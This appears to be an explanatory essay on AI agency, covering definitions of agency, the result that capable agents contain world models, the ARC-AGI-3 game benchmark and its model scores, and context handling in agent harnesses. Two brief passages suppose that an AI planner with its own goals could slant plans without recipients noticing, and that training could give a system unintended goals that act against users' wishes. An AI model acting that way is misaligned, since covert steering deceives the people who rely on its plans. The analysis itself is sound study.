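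Language models may still count as agents even though their weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people adapt once they know that their actions have different consequences, and note that it is easy to tell a person this in words. It is also easy to tell a language model. If someone asks a capable model which of two trains to catch and adds that they always do the opposite of what they are told, the model can name the wrong train so that they catch the right one.

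A model that gives only one answer can adapt only to changes that the prompt mentions. In a harness, a model with the same weights can also discover changes that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if a command deletes a file that it should have copied, the model receives the result and can try something else.

A critic could reply that the model has one fixed policy for turning prompts into answers, and that only the prompt has changed. The same could be said of a route planner whose map is updated to show a closed road. Whether the change counts as a new policy or a new input depends on how the analyst sets up the causal model. Kenton and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on the choice of variables.

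### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues, but separate adapting from having goals, which makes four. Each one needs a decision beforehand:

- **The boundary.** When a person feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
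- **The source of the action.** This depends on the variables in the causal model.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could be said to have that as its goal. Attempts to infer goals from behaviour have the same problem in mathematical form: if every outcome is worth zero, all actions are equally good, so this "goal" fits any behaviour at all.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the same input must at some point lead to a different output.

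A reference frame is a set of these four choices. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

The examples show that some choice is necessary, but Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary. There is good reason to reject the lectern's goals, since they don't help predict what it does, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could guide the selection of frames. Barandiaran and colleagues would also reject the point about boundaries, at least for living things, because the way a cell's processes depend on one another settles what belongs to it. They add that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. But they admit that modellers often have to choose whether to count something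 as ordinary interaction or as an agent adjusting its interaction.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this dependence by looking for something measurable inside the system. The test is whether the way a system transforms information depends on its own earlier states and outputs, and whether this can change over time. A simple thermostat would presumably fail. The paper presents this only as a necessary condition, so a system that passed might still not be an agent.

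### Comparing the verdicts

Some of the verdicts below come directly from the texts, while others apply a definition to a case that its authors didn't discuss.

| | Dennett | Barandiaran and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Abel and colleagues: it depends on… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermostat** | Barely | No | Only together with its design process | what counts as a goal |
| **Chess engine** | Yes | No | Partly, if it searches using the rules | what counts as adapting |
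| **Route planner** | Weakly | No | Depends on how one models the map | whether the driver is inside the boundary |
| **Model, one answer** | Yes | No | Partly, if the prompt describes the change | whether the model or the prompt is the source |
| **Model in a harness** | Yes | No, but closer | Yes, for changes it can detect | whether the harness is inside the boundary |
| **Company** | Yes | Possibly | Yes | whether the company or its staff act |

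The accounts classify a thermostat differently because they serve different purposes, not because anyone disputes how it works. Dennett wants to know when it is justified to describe a system as having beliefs and goals, while Barandiaran and colleagues want to know how a system can come to act on its own behalf. Kenton and colleagues test for behaviour that a system chooses because of its effects. Such behaviour matters for safety because it shows what the system is trying to influence.

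That test is also the most useful one for general agency, because familiar actions often have different effects in a new situation. Passing it once proves little, since even the mouse passes on its three squares. General agency depends on the range of changes a system can adapt to and how many of them it can discover for itself.

This makes agency a matter of degree. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) break the definition into three abilities that come in degrees: producing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. A thermostat has only the first, in its simplest form. Chai and Railton similarly give each system a profile across seven capacities. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton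 see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as people remember its limits.

### What an agent is made of

A definition doesn't show which parts an agent needs. One simple division has four components, which are easy to see in a person making tea:

- **Goals:** the person wants a cup of tea.
- **Implementation capacity:** they have hands and legs.
- **Situational awareness:** they know where they are, where the kettle is and what making tea involves.
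- **Planning capacity:** they can work out that they should go downstairs and put the kettle on.

To make tea, a person needs to know the kitchen, be able to plan, and want tea. Someone who knows the kitchen perfectly and can plan well, but doesn't want anything, will stay where they are.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a longer list, meant for more strongly agentic systems. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, considers both the intentional stance and the idea of maximizing expected utility insufficient for describing goal-directed behaviour, and proposes six traits. In the tea example, they work as follows:

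- **Self-awareness:** the person understands that they are part of the world and affect it. They know, for instance, that they won't be able to open the door while carrying a full tray.
- **Planning:** they consider different sequences of actions, such as using the kettle or walking to a café.
- **Consequentialism:** they choose between the plans by comparing the outcomes.
- **Scale:** they take distant and long-term effects into account. Making tea requires very little of this.
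- **Coherence:** all their efforts serve the chosen plan. They don't fill the kettle and then absent-mindedly empty it.
- **Flexibility:** if the kettle is broken, they boil water in a pan.

The first list names the parts that any working agent needs, including a way to affect the world. Ngo's list describes how an agent thinks, with each trait a matter of degree, and omits the means of acting. Someone making tea has all four components from the first list but is low on scale, one of Ngo's traits. A system that managed only one kitchen would also be low on scale, however clever it was. Scale is separate from generality, because a system could handle thousands of unfamiliar small jobs without ever considering effects beyond the next hour.

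### Can the components sit in separate systems?

A single person can have all four components, but they can also be divided between people. A guest who wants tea in a strange house can phone the owner, who knows the kitchen, for instructions. The guest supplies the goal and does the physical work, while the owner supplies most of the awareness and planning. A doctor treating an unconscious patient supplies everything except the goal, which is the patient's recovery.

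AI systems already divide the work in similar ways. A route planner supplies the plan and the knowledge of the roads, and the driver supplies the destination and the car. When a language model works in a harness, the user writes the goal, the model plans and the tools carry out the actions. The model's awareness comes partly from its weights and partly from its context window. Picturing every AI agent as a single unit, like a person, is therefore misleading.

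Dividing an agent might make it safer, because a planner doesn't seem to need goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. But a planner that did have its own goals could slant its plans towards them, and whoever received the plans might not notice.

Drawing the divisions in the wrong place can also hide what a system is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues examine a common reinforcement learning design in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts their reward. Their method identifies two agents, one that follows the advice and one that tries to predict accurately. A less detailed model of the same system correctly shows the two parts together as one agent that seeks reward. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence its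 surroundings.

A more basic objection to separating the components is that agents often act to find things out. Suppose there is an 80% chance of tea in the cupboard. Looking takes one minute and a trip to the shop takes 20, so looking first takes 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 minutes on average, compared with 20 for going straight to the shop. To determine that looking is worthwhile, the planner needs information about the goal, how uncertain the situation is and how long it takes to check. If the guest wanted water instead, the contents of the cupboard would be irrelevant. Awareness therefore depends on goals, planning and action as much as they depend on it. Chai and Railton make the point more generally, writing that "agency is a form of inquiry". Every action tests an expectation, and a surprising result shows that the agent's picture of the world needs correcting.

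This objection rules out a simple division in which one system describes the situation, another writes a complete plan and a third carries it out. It doesn't show that all the components must be in one place. Divided agents can explore if information keeps moving between the parts. The owner on the phone can say "look in the cupboard and tell me what you see", and a model can do much the same by using its harness to run a command that lists files. But somebody has to describe the situation at every exchange, and the description may leave out a detail that matters, as when the guest doesn't think to mention that the kettle has no plug.

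### Does general agency need goals of one's own?

Most AI developers assume that an agent serves someone else's goals. According to Lassiter and Bent, OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Both definitions allow a person to choose the task. Lassiter and Bent's own account of goal-directed behaviour includes the ability to form objectives.

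Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to decide how to reach a given goal, from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate goals. They require only autonomy in means for a system to count as an agent. Chai and Railton explain that a self-driving taxi has this kind of autonomy because the passenger names a destination and the car decides everything else.

Barandiaran and colleagues take the opposite view, that a system without norms of its own isn't an agent at all. They don't require every goal to originate inside the system. People follow social norms they didn't invent, but they internalize them, and failing to live up to them has consequences for the person. An equivalent is hard to find in a language model. During training, failure changes the weights, so the model does absorb standards from outside. Once the model is in use, a failed task normally leaves the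 weights unchanged, and the model's continued existence doesn't depend on the result the way a bacterium's depends on finding sugar.

Part of the dispute is about what "own" means. Ngo distinguishes the objective designers build a system for from the goals the system pursues. The two can differ because training may produce a tendency nobody intended. Such a goal would be the system's own in the sense that it guided the system's behaviour without anyone's instructions, even though the system neither chose it nor needed it to survive. A system might therefore fail the biological test and still act against its users' wishes.

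A stronger argument for goals of one's own is that they allow flexibility. Chai and Railton point out that people and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that the more of an agent's responses are built in, the less it can adapt to changing circumstances. Instructions also don't cover every new situation. If someone asks a household robot for tea and it finds a gas leak in the kitchen, following the instruction literally would be disastrous, so the robot has to replace the goal it was given with a more urgent one.

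But the robot can do this by working out what the person would want, which is still a way of serving them. It needs a good understanding of human priorities, but not a purpose of its own. Biological theory offers some support for separating these two abilities. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) distinguish agency, in which an organism anticipates events and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, from open-endedness, in which it rebuilds the norms that define its future survival. In their theory, open-endedness is a further condition and not part of agency itself.

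A bacterium has norms of its own but can pursue very few goals, in a narrow range of surroundings, while a language model in a harness can take on thousands of different goals, nearly all of which come from other people. General agency, in the sense of being able to pursue many kinds of goals in situations the system wasn't prepared for, doesn't require the system to have goals of its own. It does require the ability to form intermediate goals and to recognize when the stated goal no longer matches what the person wanted.

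## Exploring and modelling an unfamiliar environment

To choose actions for their effects, an agent needs some idea of what those effects will be. People already have this knowledge in their own kitchen, but in an unfamiliar one they have to open cupboards and try switches, then use what they find to predict what other actions would do. Similarly, an AI agent that hasn't been prepared for an environment has to explore it and build a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions.

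Researchers use the term "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* mentions models that predict how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. These models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what helps the agent decide.

### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

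Some researchers have doubted that agents need world models. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Systems like Gato, which chose actions directly from their inputs without a separate model of their surroundings, seemed to support this view.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent can't avoid learning such a model, even if nobody builds one into it. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The proof rests on four assumptions:

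- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the whole state.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The agent accepts goals with several steps in order, such as "reach this state, then that one", including goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n.
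- On every goal up to that depth, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, it achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate.

They assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. For example, the mouse on the ice reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure can give the mouse a goal that involves heading right from the middle square ten times, returning to the middle after each try. The mouse can achieve the goal by landing on the right-hand square either more than r times or at most r times, and its behaviour shows which it is aiming for.

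If r is 7, "more than 7" has a 53% chance of success, so a competent mouse chooses that. If r is 8, "at most 8" has a 76% chance, so the mouse switches to that. From this switch, the observer can infer that the unknown figure is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 tries, the mouse switches at 75, which narrows the range to between 0.744 and 0.754. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the observer can reconstruct the whole model without looking inside the mouse.

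Real agents make mistakes, which blurs the switching point. For an outcome with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent and a P of 0.75, this limit is 0.19 at a depth of 11 and 0.06 at a depth of 101. At a depth of 1,001, the limit is also 0.06 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. Even a rather unreliable agent must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit for a perfect agent at a depth of 101 is more than four times that probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event is possible.

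An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model of this kind. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. An agent with longer goals does need one, because it has to compare how likely different series of steps are to succeed.

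They also tested the method on agents that broke the fourth assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. Similarly, someone could work out the strength of gravity from a skilled juggler's movements, even if the juggler had never heard of gravity.

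The proof also applies only when the agent can see everything relevant, which is seldom true outside games. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

The theorem's most important limitation for general agency is that it covers many goals in only one environment. The mouse may be able to do everything possible on its three squares and still not know what to do on a fourth. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because it requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the temperature in a house and the reading on its thermometer always rise and fall together. An agent in that house can predict both without knowing which one drives the other. But it would need to know this to predict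 the temperature in a house where somebody has held a match to the thermometer.

The theorem also doesn't describe how an agent gets its model, since it assumes the agent is already competent. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn in advance how an environment works will have to learn some of it on the spot, and that how fast it can interact with the environment will limit how fast it learns.

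### Do language models have adequate world models?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are a poor basis for this kind of learning. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed a design with a separate module that predicts the consequences of actions and a planner that uses those predictions to choose actions. The prediction module would learn largely from video and other sensory data. It would predict only abstract features of what comes next, because details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree are unpredictable and irrelevant.

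LeCun has two main criticisms of language models. One is that text contains only a small part of what people and animals know about the physical world, because people don't write most of it down. The other is that a system that produces one token at a time doesn't predict the results of several possible actions before choosing one.

One reply is that networks can form models of things their training data doesn't show directly. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its internal activity encoded the state of the board, and when they altered that activity, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello is a very small environment, however. Richens and colleagues count this result as evidence that models can emerge without anyone designing them in, but they distinguish a representation of the current state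 from a model that predicts what actions will do.

The theorem supports both sides. It implies that a capable enough agent of any design must have learned a world model, which undermines any claim that language models can't have one because their design lacks a module for it. But it also implies that a language model without an accurate world model can't be reliable at long tasks, which is close to what LeCun predicts. Richens and colleagues see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes, because an agent that has to learn one anyway might as well learn it directly.

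LeCun's second complaint is weaker now that reasoning models can compare the likely results of different actions in the intermediate steps they write out. His first complaint, about the physical world, is harder to answer with text or simple games. But a game can show whether a language model can model *something* it has never read about.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, for this purpose. One of the public games, cd82, shows how the four abilities they test fit together. The screen shows a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. By pressing keys (exploration), the player can find out that one key rotates the container and another dips it in the paint. The player then has to work out that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes (modelling), that the aim is to reproduce the picture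 (goal-setting), and which turns and dips will produce it (planning).

There are 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the designers tried to make sure only this kind of learning would help. Players need to understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with intent. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar symbols or conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new.

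The designers also checked that the games differed from each other by trying to write one program that could solve two of them. If the joint program was less than half as long as two separate ones, the games probably had too much in common. This is a practical version of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. To rule out wins by luck, the designers ran random players and rejected levels that they could win more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some tutorials.

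Before the launch, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They saw each game once, without instructions, and a typical attempt took seven or eight minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

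On this basis, the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively but not of a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the game in 145 of those attempts (42%). All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private games are harder than the public ones.

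### Scoring and the human baseline

For each level a system completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the system took, then squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Without the squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, which the foundation considered too generous. Only actions in the game count, so the time a system spends reasoning between them doesn't affect its score.

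Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that finishes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

A low score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A system that finished every level of every game but took four times as many actions as people would score about 6%, and so might one that was as efficient as people but finished very few levels. Official tests end a run if the system takes five times the human number of actions on a level, at which point finishing the level would score only 4%.

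The first version of the human baseline was open to criticism because it used the second-best of about ten players on each level, a demanding standard to call "human". The baseline also depended partly on luck. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so one or two lucky players could set a target that others couldn't reach however well they reasoned. And because scores were capped at 100% on each level, a player who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still scored below 100% overall.

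In April 2026, the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a single level to 115%, so that high scores on some levels could make up for a low score on another. According to ARC Prize, this raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so the original baseline can't explain why AI systems did so badly at launch. The new baseline is still fairly strict because it is the median of only the players who completed the level, excluding those who gave up or ran out of time.

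### How the early models failed

In spring 2026, the foundation studied 160 recorded runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, two models slightly newer than those it had tested at launch. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It had explored well enough, but it did not combine these effects into a model of the game, so it never planned to turn the container to the right angle and then dip it to copy the picture.

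Models also mistook the games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 thought it was playing Breakout, a brick-breaking game, when it actually had to match combinations of keys. The broad knowledge that Agüera y Arcas sees as the source of generality hindered them here, because they saw a slight visual resemblance and assumed many rules that didn't apply.

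The third problem was winning a level for the wrong reasons. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept acting on that theory and never recovered. This fits Richens and colleagues' proof that a system can achieve short goals with a poor model of its surroundings but needs a more accurate one for longer goals.

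The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it with confidence, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Modelling an unfamiliar environment requires both coming up with enough hypotheses and recognising when the evidence is good enough to drop the rest.

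Some of the difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than reasoning about them. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two by imitating the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. On these versions, people no longer took fewer steps than AI systems. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text.

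The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed for such games, although the image format was the same. So the model could get the information it needed from the screen, given the right help. This may still have been harder for the model than for a person, because a person sees shapes at a glance and the model has to make sense of 4,096 cells.

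### The rise in scores, and what Astra did differently

The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Under these conditions, the record score rose from almost zero to over 80% within nine months.

| 2026 | Model | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
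| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. OpenAI objected to it at the time, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness discarded reasoning the model needed. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Fable 5.2, which was ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%.

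The models' representations of the games changed along with their scores. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. In the mirror game, such an equation gives the result of every possible move, whereas the earlier models had kept returning to loose comparisons with other games.

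ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described each game in a compact shorthand it invented. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in the right order. Other models also kept notes, but Astra's were more precise and left out more irrelevant detail.

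These notes are a written world model, so anyone can read what the system believes about the game and check whether it is right. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer a model from an agent's choices. The notes separate the state of the game from the rules that change it, so that Astra can work out the effect of a series of moves before making any of them. They also leave less room for the mistakes that the earlier models made, because a rule that predicts an object's next position is easier to refute than a vague idea that a game is "like Breakout".

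Astra built more elaborate models when it could also write and run code. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols as it discovered each feature. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Other researchers have built this method into the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against everything seen so far and use it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this method and 13% without it. The public games are the easier ones, and Zeng and colleagues ran the harder public games twice and kept the better score. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that the model could already do most of the reasoning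 and mainly lacked the habit of turning its observations into rules and testing them.

A smaller model can do well with a similar approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used an openly available model on a single graphics card. The entry tested its hypotheses in short bursts of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it can't be credited to the files alone.

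How far these results reflect general agency depends partly on how new the games were to the models. The foundation kept the private games secret and deliberately made them different from the public ones, so the models can't have memorized them. But it had released three games in this format as early as July 2025, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games. Such a model would still have to discover each game's rules, but its training on similar rules would help. The people tested had no such preparation, apart from any video games they had played.

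### Fewer actions than people

Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, even once those systems could finish the games. It now thinks that leading models tend to either fail to understand how a game works or play it about as efficiently as a person or better.

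This comparison comes from a run in which Astra scored 98.6% in a harness that used context-management features from its maker, OpenAI. The 96% figure doesn't apply to the standard harness. The median human is also easier to beat than the second-best player used in the original rules, although a system that took half as many actions as the median human would probably beat that player on many levels too.

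Counting actions measures how much experience a system needs, which Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasizes, but not how much work goes into each decision. Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game, not counting bonuses. A participant in a 90-minute session also had good reason to press a key and see what happened, while Astra could reason at length before every move. Some of its advantage may therefore come from thinking longer rather than learning more from each observation. Thinking longer may still be worthwhile for an agent in the real world, where computation often costs less than mistakes.

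### What closed-ended games leave out

ARC Prize accepts that its games are much simpler than the real world. Their rules are fixed and deterministic, so an action that works once will work again under the same conditions. Many real environments respond differently to the same action, so an agent has to decide whether a surprising result was chance or a sign that its model is wrong. The rules can also change after the agent has learned them, as when a company switches accounting software.

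The games also stay still until the player acts, which is why Astra could think for so long. When an agent manages a warehouse or negotiates with a supplier, its model of the situation goes out of date while it is thinking. It also has to predict the behaviour of people who are trying to predict what it will do.

Exploring a game carries almost no risk, because a player can restart a level after a mistake. The score also counts every action equally. In a company's accounts, looking up a balance and sending a payment might each count as one action, but only looking up the balance is a safe way to learn how the system works. A good explorer would try the harmless actions first, even if this took more steps and lowered its score. The theorem also leaves out this risk, because it assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was.

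Finally, every game has a winning state that somebody designed and that the player can recognize on reaching it, so setting a goal in ARC-AGI-3 means guessing what the designer had in mind. Outside games, an agent may have to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, or whether it has done enough, with nothing on the screen to confirm it. An agent could also understand its surroundings well at the start of a job and lose track of them by the end. ARC-AGI-3 is unlikely to reveal this failure because each game takes most people less than ten minutes. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will turn to tasks that require new ideas.

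## Handling context within a long task

An agent needs to have what it has learned about how its surroundings behave available when it acts, perhaps hundreds of steps later. Suppose an agent is moving a company's accounts to new software. At step 12, it notices that one supplier appears under two names. At step 400, it finds two copies of the same invoice, one under each name. If it has lost its earlier discovery, it may pay the supplier twice.

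Context handling means deciding what to keep, drop, summarize and look up during a task. It is separate from the size of the context window, which limits how much a model can take into account at once. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information an agent is accessing, which is in its window, from the information accessible to it, which it could fetch with a tool. Context handling determines what moves between the two. The paper estimates that the window holds between 100,000 and a million tokens, while the accessible record can exceed 10 million.

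A window big enough for the whole history wouldn't solve the problem, because models don't use everything in it equally well. In 2024, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that language models were less likely to use a fact in the middle of a long input than one near the beginning or end. In 2025, Kelly Hong and colleagues found that newer models also became less reliable as inputs grew, which is known as "context rot". In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a fuller window can still slightly impair its models. A model can even improve at long tasks while getting worse at reasoning over long inputs, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis found when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor and used office work as the long tasks, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

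### How systems manage a growing history

The simplest method is rolling truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages once the history passes a limit. In the harness that the ARC Prize Foundation used for its unfamiliar games in July 2026, the limit was 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a board of 64 by 64 cells takes 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about 42 boards at most. Two of the shortest games in Fox and colleagues' tests took their agent a median of 157 and 213 actions to complete. A model would therefore lose its first discoveries well before the end, although the later levels in *ARC-AGI-3* build on them. The accounts agent would likewise lose the supplier's second name, because it discovered the name early.

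However, truncation takes little compute, and an agent that uses it can still play well. The small-model agent that won the foundation's first mid-competition prize in June 2026 kept only its instructions and recent history, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). Its developers, Tufa Labs, found that the model performed worse with hand-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

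A model can protect information from truncation by writing notes to itself. The runner-up for the same prize refreshed its notes about every ten steps. However, a model has to predict what will matter later when it writes the notes. At step 12, for example, the accounts agent has no invoices to compare, so it might record only that it has checked the supplier list.

A harness can either discard a reasoning model's private intermediate steps or keep them for the next turn. If it discards them, the model has a record of what it did but not why. The accounts agent might have a record that it postponed a payment, but not that it did so because it suspected a duplicate. Retained reasoning is harder for outsiders to check than notes, because AI companies often keep it hidden. For example, ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves between Astra's moves.

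Compaction shortens the history by summarizing it when the context window is nearly full. Unlike truncation, it can preserve an early discovery, but only if the summary includes it. The summarizer has to guess what will be relevant, as with notes, and each new summary is based partly on the last.

An agent can store information in files on disk instead of keeping it in its context window. In Frieder's competition entry, each agent's files persisted from one context window to the next and held reusable scripts as well as rules. A saved script lets the agent repeat a procedure without working it out again from a description. The entry did no training on the test games, so anything an agent learned about a game had to be in its context or its files.

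Fox and colleagues went further with PRO-LONG, in which the harness adds every observation, action and outcome to a log. The agent searches this log with text-search commands and short programs. For example, it can find every point at which the score changed and look at the actions just before it. The agent can therefore wait until it knows what it needs before deciding what is relevant. At step 400, the accounts agent could search for the bank account number on both invoices and find the entry from step 12. A shorter record is easier to search, but it may leave out details that turn out to matter later. Fox and colleagues argue that agents no longer have to accept that risk, because they are now good enough at programming to search a complete record.

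### The same model in two harnesses

The clearest evidence that these choices matter comes from running the same model in different harnesses. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the foundation's private games. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the model's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. The official harness discarded all the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves with brief notes, and then cut the oldest moves from that record.

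OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI was testing its own product on the public games. It also didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell from this result how much each one contributed.

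In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on private games. It tested its notes-only Standard harness against the Provider Adapter, which adds OpenAI's own retained reasoning and compaction. It ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
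|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is still 36 points when both are at maximum effort. The gap is much wider at low effort, where Astra scored 98.0% in the harness that preserved its reasoning and 17.5% in the one that didn't. Thinking harder before each move helped little when the reasoning was preserved but made a large difference when it wasn't, probably because Astra then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes every time.

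That explanation doesn't fit the bottom row, where Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model that isn't reasoning privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness preserves. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result.

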